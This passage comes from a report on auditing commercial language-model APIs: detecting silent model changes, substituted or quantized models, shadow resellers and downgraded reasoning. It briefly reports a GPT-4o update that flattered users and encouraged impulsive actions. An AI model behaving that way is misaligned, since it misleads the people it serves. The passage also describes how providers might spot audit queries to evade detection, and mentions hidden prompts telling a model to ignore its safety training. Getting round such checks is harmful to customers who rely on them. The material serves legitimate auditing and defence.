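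Exact ties occur in practice because computers round the scores; scores that could take any value would almost never tie. Near-ties behave like ties because the scores vary slightly between requests. The auditor finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. In a test of 131 inexpensive endpoints, 1,000 prompts were enough to find at least one border input on 73% of them. Chauvin and colleagues excluded costly endpoints, so the success rate on the most expensive models is unknown.

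After finding the prompts, the auditor samples each one 50 times as a reference, then returns later and sends each prompt three times. If two tokens are tied and nothing has changed, all three answers to a prompt will still be the same token 25% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ for each token, doubled). An auditor who raised the alarm whenever any prompt gave three identical answers would therefore wrongly accuse an honest provider on 25% of visits using one prompt, and on 76% using five. All five prompts would each give three identical answers only about 0.1% of the time.

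The researchers therefore average over the prompts. For each prompt, they compute the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference. This distance runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no tokens in common. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, a two-to-one split in the new answers gives a distance of 0.17, and three identical answers give 0.5. An unchanged model averages 0.25 over many visits, while a model that now always returns one of the tied tokens gives 0.5 every time.

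With five prompts, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 in the laboratory, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. Using logprobs is still cheaper where a provider offers them.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This pattern would almost never occur by chance, but the rule excludes any change that a provider reversed within four days. Eight endpoints met the rule, which is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the logprob survey, but the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so the difference is not evidence that changes became more common.

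One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which shows that on January 29, 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model about twice the size. Two more changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected a DeepSeek model that Together had redirected to a newer version on January 23. The researchers suggest that these providers may have made a similar swap, but their only evidence is the timing. The causes of the other five changes remain unknown.

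### What providers found when they investigated

Providers' accounts of faults identify some causes that outside tests can't. They also show how long a fault can last even when the provider has full access to its systems.

In 2025, Anthropic described a routing fault that sent some Claude requests to the wrong kind of server. The fault began on August 5 and peaked on August 31, when it affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began investigating only in late August and deployed a fix on September 4. By then, about 30% of Claude Code users had had at least one message misrouted. Two other faults overlapped with this one. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes dropped the most probable token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

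Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, an outside monitor sending one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of receiving any affected replies in a day. It would still have sent only one request during the worst hour.

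In April 2026 Anthropic published a second postmortem, about Claude Code. Besides the lower reasoning effort and the limit on answer length, it described a fault in how the program handled old reasoning. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to clear a session's earlier reasoning once if the user had been away for over an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude continued its task while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things and repeat itself. Code reviews and automated tests missed the fault, and because of two unrelated experiments, Anthropic's staff didn't see it. The company took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

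All three changes affected Claude Code and related products but not the API. A monitor that sent "x" to the API would have correctly reported no change while Claude Code's users were getting worse answers. A monitor inside Claude Code would also have missed the reasoning fault if it started a fresh session each time.

OpenAI's best-known reversal involved an April 25 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to roll it back on April 28. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off" before launch, but that OpenAI released it because it did well in A/B tests, in which different users get different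 versions. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had by then received five major updates since its launch.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its programming assistant had been getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small faults, along with changes in behavior over time that new features had encouraged, but no conclusive large problem that would explain a steady decline.

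### Why complaints are weak evidence

User complaints helped reveal both of Anthropic's sets of faults, so they are worth a provider's attention, but they are much less useful for establishing that a model has changed. Some users complain every week, and Anthropic found the early reports in both 2025 and 2026 hard to distinguish from the usual variation.

A chatbot's users also change over time, noticing more of its limitations as they use it and perhaps giving it harder work. In 2023 Willison thought this was the most likely explanation for complaints about GPT-4, though he considered OpenAI's lack of release notes more important. In April 2026 he wrote that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems". Both judgments were reasonable, but a reader could not have distinguished the two cases from the complaints alone.

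Many reports that a model has changed leave out the details needed to check them. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model now reasoned for only two or three seconds. The user believed that Codex offered only one GPT-5, but another user listed five versions, each with several reasoning and speed settings, and had noticed no drop. The first user may have experienced a real change, a different setting or a run of bad answers.

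A complaint is stronger when logs support it. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing files first. InfoQ (2026) reports that the symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's later postmortem, although the postmortem did not confirm all her claims. Because the tasks in ordinary work may also change, logs of that work can't fully isolate a change in the service. A monitor avoids this problem by sending the same request every time.

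### From an alarm to a cause

An auditor who repeats a fixed prompt can detect when the outputs change, but not why. New weights, lower precision, an edited system prompt, a different graphics chip and an update to the serving software can all shift the probability of the first token after "x". Chauvin and colleagues did not try to distinguish these causes, arguing that any systematic change can affect reproducibility and that providers should disclose it. They suggest using logprob tracking as a cheap first alarm that prompts a more thorough investigation.

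The size of a detected change doesn't show how harmful it is. A new chip might change which of two equally likely tokens the model picks without making any answer worse. A provider could also shorten its answers at busy times without altering the first token. To learn whether a change matters, the auditor has to return to behavioral tests, which are expensive and hard to score.

Kaplan proposes a stricter way to measure changes in traits such as compliance with harmful requests. The auditor first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then measures how well the test detects changes of known size. If the test finds no change, the auditor reports how large a change it could have missed. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points in two small open models.

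In the same experiments, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An auditor who tests a hosted model only at its default reasoning setting could therefore miss a change in the weights that affects its answers when a customer or the provider turns the reasoning down.

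## Testing an endpoint against a reference copy of the model

Tests that detect changes can't catch a provider that has served a cheaper model since its first day. To catch this, an auditor needs to know what the real model would have written. If the model is open, the auditor can run a reference copy on a rented graphics chip and compare the two sets of answers.

The simplest test is to compare outputs at temperature zero, where two copies of a model should return identical text. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 queries and never got matching outputs across services. Small numerical differences between machines can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

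Cai and colleagues also tried text classifiers, which guess which model wrote an answer. On quantized copies, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A single answer gives almost no evidence of a small shift in probabilities, so the auditor has to compare many answers from each source.

### How model equality testing works

Gao and colleagues treat the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

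1. The auditor picks a set of prompts. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. The auditor collects answers from the endpoint and from the reference copy, with the same decoding settings on both sides. Ten answers per prompt makes 250 per side.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the two have the same token.
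4. The auditor averages these counts over pairs within the reference sample (A), pairs within the endpoint sample (B) and pairs with one answer from each (C), and computes

   D = A + B − 2C

5. The auditor works out how often chance alone would produce a D this large.

If the endpoint runs the same model as the reference, its answers agree with reference answers about as often as reference answers agree with each other, and D is near zero. D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gao and colleagues define as a squared distance between the two sources.

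Suppose the auditor sends only "For breakfast she ate" and collects three answers from each side, with each word counting as one token.

| Source | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | toast and jam | toast and tea | eggs and tea |
| Endpoint | porridge with milk | porridge with tea | toast with milk |

The three pairs of reference answers agree in 2, 1 and 2 positions, so A is 5/3. The endpoint's three pairs agree in 2, 2 and 1 positions, so B is also 5/3. The nine mixed pairs agree in four positions in total, so C is 4/9. D is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 8/9, or about 2.44.

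To get a p-value by permutation, the auditor pools all six answers and splits them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways. The real grouping gives the largest D of the ten (the next largest is 0.78), so the p-value is 0.1. This is the lowest p-value possible with ten groupings, so six answers are too few to support an accusation at the 5% level, however different they look. With four answers per side there would be 35 groupings, and the p-value could be as low as about 0.03.

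The other way to get a p-value is simulation. The auditor draws two fresh samples from the reference copy, computes D, and repeats this many times to learn how large D gets when both samples come from the same model. This takes the auditor more computation than permutation does, but permutation can reduce the test's power.

Counting matching positions is a crude way to compare sentences, and it can miss some differences. Gao and colleagues chose it because more exact alternatives do worse on small samples. For example, a test based on identical answers can't detect a difference when long answers never repeat.

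### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

Before testing real companies, Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They quantized five Llama and Mistral models and also watermarked them, adjusting the choice of words so that software can later recognize the text. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power was 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect 16-bit weights, a mild reduction in precision that few customers would object to. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 training examples.

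Most endpoints return text rather than tokens, so an outside auditor has to compare outputs character by character, which lowers the test's statistical power. Even so, the test caught every swap between models from different families. It caught swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. A smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute for a provider that wants to save money, and it is also one of the hardest to detect.

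In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies and flagged 11. They accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as honest settings, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from the reference copy's at both settings. They set the false-alarm rate of each test at 1% and repeated each test on ten samples. The three sets of prompts cost $0.14, $0.83 and $0.93 on the most expensive endpoint, and less than two cents in total on the cheapest.

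Every Perplexity endpoint failed every test. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's sample answers covered the same subjects as the reference answers but varied less, which suggests a cause other than a swapped model, such as a lower temperature than the auditor requested.

All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the authors shared nothing with Together or any other audited provider before publication. The code and a dataset of a million answers are public, so others can check the method. The verdicts date from 2024, so a customer choosing a host today would have to run the test again.

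### Honest reasons for a difference

An endpoint can fail the test even if the provider runs exactly the weights it advertises. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured the effect of the serving software alone. They ran five open models on one type of graphics chip, with the same 16-bit weights and prompts and at temperature zero, and changed only the inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates text.

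In the most extreme case, a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on a school mathematics test with the reference software but 61.9% with the engine Ollama, and more than a quarter of its answers changed. Qwen3 4B's scores on the same test stayed within 0.4 percentage points across all the engines. Pape and colleagues traced the gaps partly to each engine's default settings, which can be corrected, and partly to numerical drift from the shortcuts that make engines fast.

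Customers can also cause differences. Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, received many reports of odd benchmark scores after releasing K2 Thinking. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode in its own API. Its engineers still found widespread differences between third-party hosts and the official API, and warned that users may be unable to tell a weak model from a badly run one.

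Small differences between hosts seem to be normal. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers of one open model in pairs and could tell the two providers apart by their text in 14 of the 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and to differences in the low-level code that does the arithmetic. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify a hosted service, since hosts also differ in context limits, safety filters and other settings.

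If almost every host differs slightly from the reference copy, a test of exact equality will flag nearly all of them once the sample is large enough. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable and build them into the null hypothesis, as Gao and colleagues did for 16-bit weights.

In the later version of their paper, Cai and colleagues conclude that methods based on log probabilities fail because of normal variation in production systems. The logprob tracking used by Chauvin and colleagues still works because it compares an endpoint with its own past, so a constant offset caused by the endpoint's hardware or software cancels out. An auditor with a reference copy on another machine can't easily tell such an offset from a substituted model.

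### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Gao and colleagues' test needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider may notice the repeated prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the endpoint each question only once and sample repeatedly from the reference copy on the auditor's own machine.

For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the reference copy, then scores all 101. Each token in an answer has a rank in the reference copy's list of likely next tokens. In the breakfast example, toast has rank 1, eggs rank 2 and porridge rank 3. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer full of unlikely words gets a high score. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores and found that this one separated models best.

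The auditor then finds the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers, so it is equally likely to have any rank among them. Over many prompts, the shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they are from an even spread. With *n* prompts and the shares sorted from smallest to largest as r₁ to rₙ, the statistic is

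ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spaced shares would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. An endpoint with shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 gets a test statistic of 0.023, which is unremarkable. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, because the endpoint keeps returning words to which the reference copy assigns low probability.

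Zhu and colleagues ran their test and the MMD test on 100 API answers each, varying the share of answers that came from a quantized copy. The table shows each test's power averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%. A test that couldn't tell the models apart would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
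| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did better on all the 4-bit copies, though only slightly on Llama. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on them.

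On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and at Novita in more than 94% of trials, while the same model on another type of graphics chip usually passed. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which failed the MMD test every time but the rank-based test in only 19% of trials. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD failure rate fell from 100% to 21%, so the original result was not good evidence that the provider had changed the model.

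### Why partial substitution is hard to catch

A provider can send only some requests to a substitute model. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of requests went to a substitute, the power of the MMD test fell to about its false-alarm rate, so it flagged the dishonest provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

The arithmetic explains most of this. Let P stand for the real model's distribution of answers, S for the substitute's, and r for the share of requests that go to the substitute. The endpoint's answers then follow the mixture

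Q = (1 − r)P + rS

On average, Q differs from P by only r times as much as S does. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to r² times its value for a full swap. It is 25 times smaller at 20% substitution and 100 times smaller at 10%. The chance variation in the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the auditor needs roughly 1/r² times as many answers as for a full swap. If 250 answers are enough to catch a full swap, a 10% swap takes around 25,000.

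The same rule holds for simple counts. In the breakfast example, the real model answers "toast" 70% of the time and a weaker model answers it 50% of the time. To catch a full swap four times out of five, the auditor needs about 35 requests. If only a tenth of the requests go to the weaker model, the auditor needs about 3,300.

Detecting partial substitution takes fewer requests if the substitute sometimes writes things the real model almost never would. Suppose half of the substitute's answers contain "waffles", and the real model's answers never do. If the provider substitutes 10% of requests, each request has a 5% chance of returning "waffles", and 45 requests have a 90% chance of returning it at least once. A full swap would need only four requests. The number needed grows as 1/r, where r is the fraction of requests substituted, rather than 1/r², because the auditor is looking for individual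 answers that reveal the substitute rather than a shift in the average.

Zhang and colleagues proved this more generally. They ask for random digits or strings, whose distribution differs between models, and flag answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. Among 17 models on OpenRouter, distinguishing an honest endpoint from one with 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% substitution took about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries respectively, close to the 1/r pattern. These figures measure how well the method ranks endpoints, but a test with a preset false-alarm rate showed nearly the same pattern when it had enough reference answers for calibration. For their main audit, they used a more cautious version that estimates in advance how often an honest endpoint gives an unusual answer and keeps that estimate fixed. This guards against false alarms, but the number of queries needed grows as 1/r². With 80 queries,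 it caught 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

Those results also leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which Zhang and colleagues had set aside because the two models' answers were too alike. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as two from the Qwen3 family.

### Counting outliers while allowing for honest settings

*API-TAIL*, published by TokenRhythm Technologies in October 2026, also looks for individual answers that don't fit. It works on ordinary prompts and allows for a wide range of legitimate settings. It is based on the idea that a legitimate change, such as a different temperature, shifts all the answers slightly, whereas partial substitution leaves most of them unchanged and makes a few very unusual.

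The auditor sends 200 different prompts, keeps one answer to each, and feeds the answers through the reference copy to see how probable it finds each token. A token's surprisal is its logprob with the sign reversed. The reference copy's probabilities also determine how much surprisal to expect at that point in the text (the entropy) and how much it normally varies. Each answer gets the score

z = Σ (surprisal − entropy) / √(Σ variance)

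where both sums run over the answer's tokens. In the breakfast example the entropy is 0.80 and the variance 0.49. "Toast" alone scores −0.6 and "porridge" 2.1. One porridge is nothing unusual. A four-token answer that made an equally unlikely choice every time would score 4.3.

Next, the auditor recalculates the scores for every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the temperature that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This absorbs changes that affect the whole batch, even if something other than temperature caused them. The auditor then counts how many answers still score above 3.

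Some honest endpoints also produce outliers, so the auditor sets the threshold by simulating audits of honest endpoints. The auditor generates answers from the reference copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, sampling cutoffs, penalties on repeated words, default system prompts and lower-precision weights. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of outliers that only 5% of the simulated audits exceed, then uses the largest of these numbers as the threshold. In TokenRhythm's experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 outliers out of 200.

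TokenRhythm tested 26 OpenRouter endpoints presumed honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint's false-alarm rate exceeded 6.9%. Qwen's developer applies a penalty on its endpoint, and the audit would have flagged that endpoint 27% of the time if the calibration had left out the penalties.

TokenRhythm chose these "honest" endpoints based on their advertised precision, their documentation and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. None of this establishes which weights ran. The low rate could also come partly from a provider whose substitution the test can't detect.

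To measure power, TokenRhythm mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the genuine model. The table shows the power when 10% of 200 answers came from the substitute. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature, while long answers had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
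|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

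Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit never detected this substitute when it supplied 10% of the answers, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. Power was only 0.07 when it supplied a quarter of them. Long answers from the same model on another host gave 0.69, so the host's settings must matter as well as the model. Perhaps the developer's defaults exclude improbable tokens, which would leave few outliers to count.

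Under the same calibration, both the MMD test and the rank-based test had zero power against 10% substitution with 200 short answers. Both tests measure a shift in the whole batch, and legitimate differences in settings can easily cause a larger shift than a 10% swap. The result is plausible, but TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests itself and judged them by a standard that its own method was designed to meet.

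TokenRhythm set aside ten other endpoints that injected a system prompt, ignored the temperature setting or used 4-bit floating-point weights. The endpoint that differed mainly in having a system prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. Most of the Gemma endpoints in this group passed on short answers but failed between 13% and 53% of audits on long ones. Customers may want to know about all three practices, but they couldn't tell from a failed audit which one they had found.

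An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics chip, but the auditor needs the model's weights. Many APIs return log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens. When TokenRhythm limited its scoring to the top 20 tokens, the test's statistical power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. The evidence comes from tokens to which the real model assigns very low probability, and these are seldom in the top 20.

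### When a provider recognizes the test

All these calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. If it recognizes test queries and sends them to the genuine model, the auditor sees only the genuine model's outputs, so the test's power equals its false-alarm rate no matter how many queries are sent.

Providers can easily spot some test queries. Benchmark questions are public, and a prompt repeated ten times or a request for a string of random digits looks unlike normal use. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider could identify repeated prompts with the caching systems that many services already use to save work.

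Zhu and colleagues address this by drawing their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and sending each prompt only once. TokenRhythm also takes many of its prompts from WildChat. If the provider can't tell audit prompts from customers' prompts, it has to substitute at the same rate on both, so the audit measures the rate customers get. But WildChat is public, so a determined provider could keep a list of its prompts.

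An auditor can instead write new prompts and keep them secret. The provider has a copy of each prompt after its first use, so a long-running audit needs a steady supply of new ones. A customer could avoid test queries by checking the answers to its everyday requests. The rank-based test and API-TAIL both make this possible in principle because they need only one answer per prompt.

Natural prompts don't protect against a provider that knows how the test works. Such a provider might substitute another model only where it expects the two models to write much the same thing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against such a provider. Substituting this selectively would save the provider less money, but nobody has measured how much less.

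### Auditing without running the model

Most auditors lack the hardware to run the largest open models, but they can use the developer's own API as the reference instead. Moonshot has released a set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, that compares a host's results with those of Moonshot's official service. The tests first check that the host enforces the right decoding settings, then cover image reading, long mathematical answers and the use of software tools. Moonshot chose the long answers because they expose memory faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

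A host can use the verifier to find its own mistakes, and Moonshot offers hosts early access to new models for this purpose. A customer who relies on the method has to trust the developer instead of the host. If the official API changes or has a fault, an accurate host will look wrong. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it is testing its competitors, but anyone with enough hardware can repeat most of the tests.

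Another option is to compare the hosts with each other. *Forty Questions* (October 2026) reported an audit of 104 endpoints for 14 open models on OpenRouter, which took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. For each of the 96 endpoints it could score, the audit used a permutation test to compare the endpoint's one-word answers with the pooled answers from other hosts of the same model on the same day. It then corrected the results for the number of endpoints.

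Comparing hosts with each other doesn't require the model's weights or GPUs, and every endpoint gets the same questions on the same day. But it can only identify a host that differs from the rest. If most hosts quantize a model heavily, the outlier will be the host that serves the original weights.

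## Identifying closed models and checking resellers

For a closed model, the best available reference is the developer's own API. If a reseller (or relay) claims to pass requests on to GPT-5, the auditor can send the same questions to the reseller and to OpenAI and compare the answers.

This comparison assumes that the official endpoint is genuine. If OpenAI served a cheaper model under the name GPT-5, an honest reseller would pass on that model's answers, and they would still match the official endpoint's. Outsiders have no independent standard for what GPT-5 should write, so they can only compare the official endpoint with its own past answers or with itself under different settings.

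### Asking a model its name

Cai and colleagues showed that a system prompt can override a model's answer about what it is, and that models can rarely state their size or precision correctly. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that many models misidentify themselves even without such a prompt. Few of the models tested correctly gave their own name or origin, and only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4. The usual cause is training on text written by other models, often OpenAI's. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes related errors, such as models that claim another model's abilities or link to another company's documentation.

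Newer models still make these mistakes under indirect questioning. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid identity questions in stories, puzzles and images, and asked up to three follow-up questions. The 16 models they tested directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations. Kimi K2.5 did so in 61% and K2.6 in 11%. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence that a model has been swapped, and a right name is no better as evidence that it hasn't, because a dishonest reseller can put that name in the system prompt.

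### Fingerprints from chosen questions

A false answer can still help identify a model if that model gives it consistently and others don't. Fingerprinting uses this by comparing a service's answers to chosen questions with a record of how known models answer them. Pasquini and colleagues built an early version for security testers who want to know which model an application runs.

1. They collected about 50 questions and searched for a set whose answers differ between models but stay similar when one model gets different system prompts or temperatures. The pool included questions about the model's creator, harmful requests that models refuse in characteristic words, and sentences that mix languages. The search settled on eight questions.
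2. They put the questions to 42 models, each under 75 configurations, and recorded the answers.
3. They trained a small neural network to recognize each model from its answers.
4. To identify an unknown service, the tester sends it the eight questions, and the network picks the most likely model.

The network was right 95.3% of the time on system prompts and settings it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was lowest, about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with fine-tuned versions of the same model.

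This classifier can only name one of its 42 models, even if the service runs a different one. A second version turns the answers into a list of numbers, called a signature, and finds the nearest signature in a database. Users can add new models to the database without retraining the network, but accuracy on models added this way was 81%. A separate check for whether a model is missing from the database was right about 82% of the time.

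A provider that knows the questions can interfere with identification. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated a service that altered its answers to two kinds of question, identification accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other kinds of question restored most of it.

### The shadow API audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) audits "shadow APIs". These services resell access to official models, often in countries the developer doesn't serve, without documenting where they send requests.

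The researchers found the services through academic code. They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language-model API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of those APIs, which led to more projects and services, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

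For closer testing, the team chose three popular services that were open to the public and offered all the models it wanted to test. It checked eight models on each, 24 endpoints in all, between September and December 2025.

Some of the gaps in accuracy were very large. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points lower through one service than through Google. Another service scored within 2.6 points of the official APIs on average across the mathematics and science tests.

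To compare safety, the researchers sent harmful requests disguised with known jailbreaks, and a judge model scored the harmfulness of the replies. On one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. On another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller, both very low. A safety researcher using the resellers would have seriously underestimated how vulnerable the real Gemini is to the first jailbreak.

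LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised. It matched another three to the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from that model's official signature.

### Consistent with deception, but not proof

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked their tools on six endpoints they set up themselves, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, we would expect fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints to be flagged.

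LLMmap did much worse in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 genuine endpoints would fail. The two teams configured LLMmap differently, so neither rate applies exactly to the other's work, but a single failed match is not enough to show that a reseller swapped the model.

Some of the individual matches may also be wrong. Four of the 11 pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Such a substitution is unlikely to save money, so LLMmap may have confused related models. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its mathematics scores were only 2 to 8 points below those of the official GPT-5. A nine-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to score that well, so the services may have been running a stronger model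 that was missing from the database. Gao and colleagues' equality test also found that these two endpoints differed from OpenAI's, so the evidence that they differed is stronger than the evidence for which model they served.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint is sold as one model but its fingerprint matches another. They say that a fingerprint match is evidence of the backend's identity but not proof, and that such a mismatch does not establish the operator's intent. A reseller, for example, could have bought access from a supplier that swapped the model.

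### Checking how much reasoning a customer gets

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official fingerprint at all three services, even though it lost about 47 points on the medical questions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model with its reasoning reduced or switched off, which an identity test can't rule out.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test for resellers that secretly lower the reasoning effort a customer pays for. The auditor sends a new puzzle twice, once at the paid effort and once at a lower effort, in random order, and software scores both answers. If the reseller has reduced the paid request to the lower effort, each answer is equally likely to be better, so the paid answer would win on seven puzzles in a row only about 0.8% of the time.

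To decide when to stop, the auditor keeps an imaginary stake that starts at 1 and bets part of it on the paid answer in each round. If the reseller is cheating, the bets are fair, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the auditor stops and certifies the service.

The method certified 20 of 27 models, in as few as 14 requests and for as little as $0.001. In a controlled test, it wrongly certified 3.7% of downgraded services. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model. A failure is meaningful only for the 20 models that pass when served honestly. A pass doesn't rule out a smaller downgrade, since a reseller that reduced "max" effort to "medium" could still beat a "low" control. The method needs no reference, so an auditor can also use it on the developer's own API.

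### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues designed their method to avoid false alarms caused by system prompts and settings. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and even a single model gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. Between these extremes, a model gives correct answers about facts at the limit of what it has learned and repeats certain errors every time. Other models are less likely to give the same answers.

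1. The auditor asks the official endpoint to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 subjects, such as boiling points and drug half-lives.
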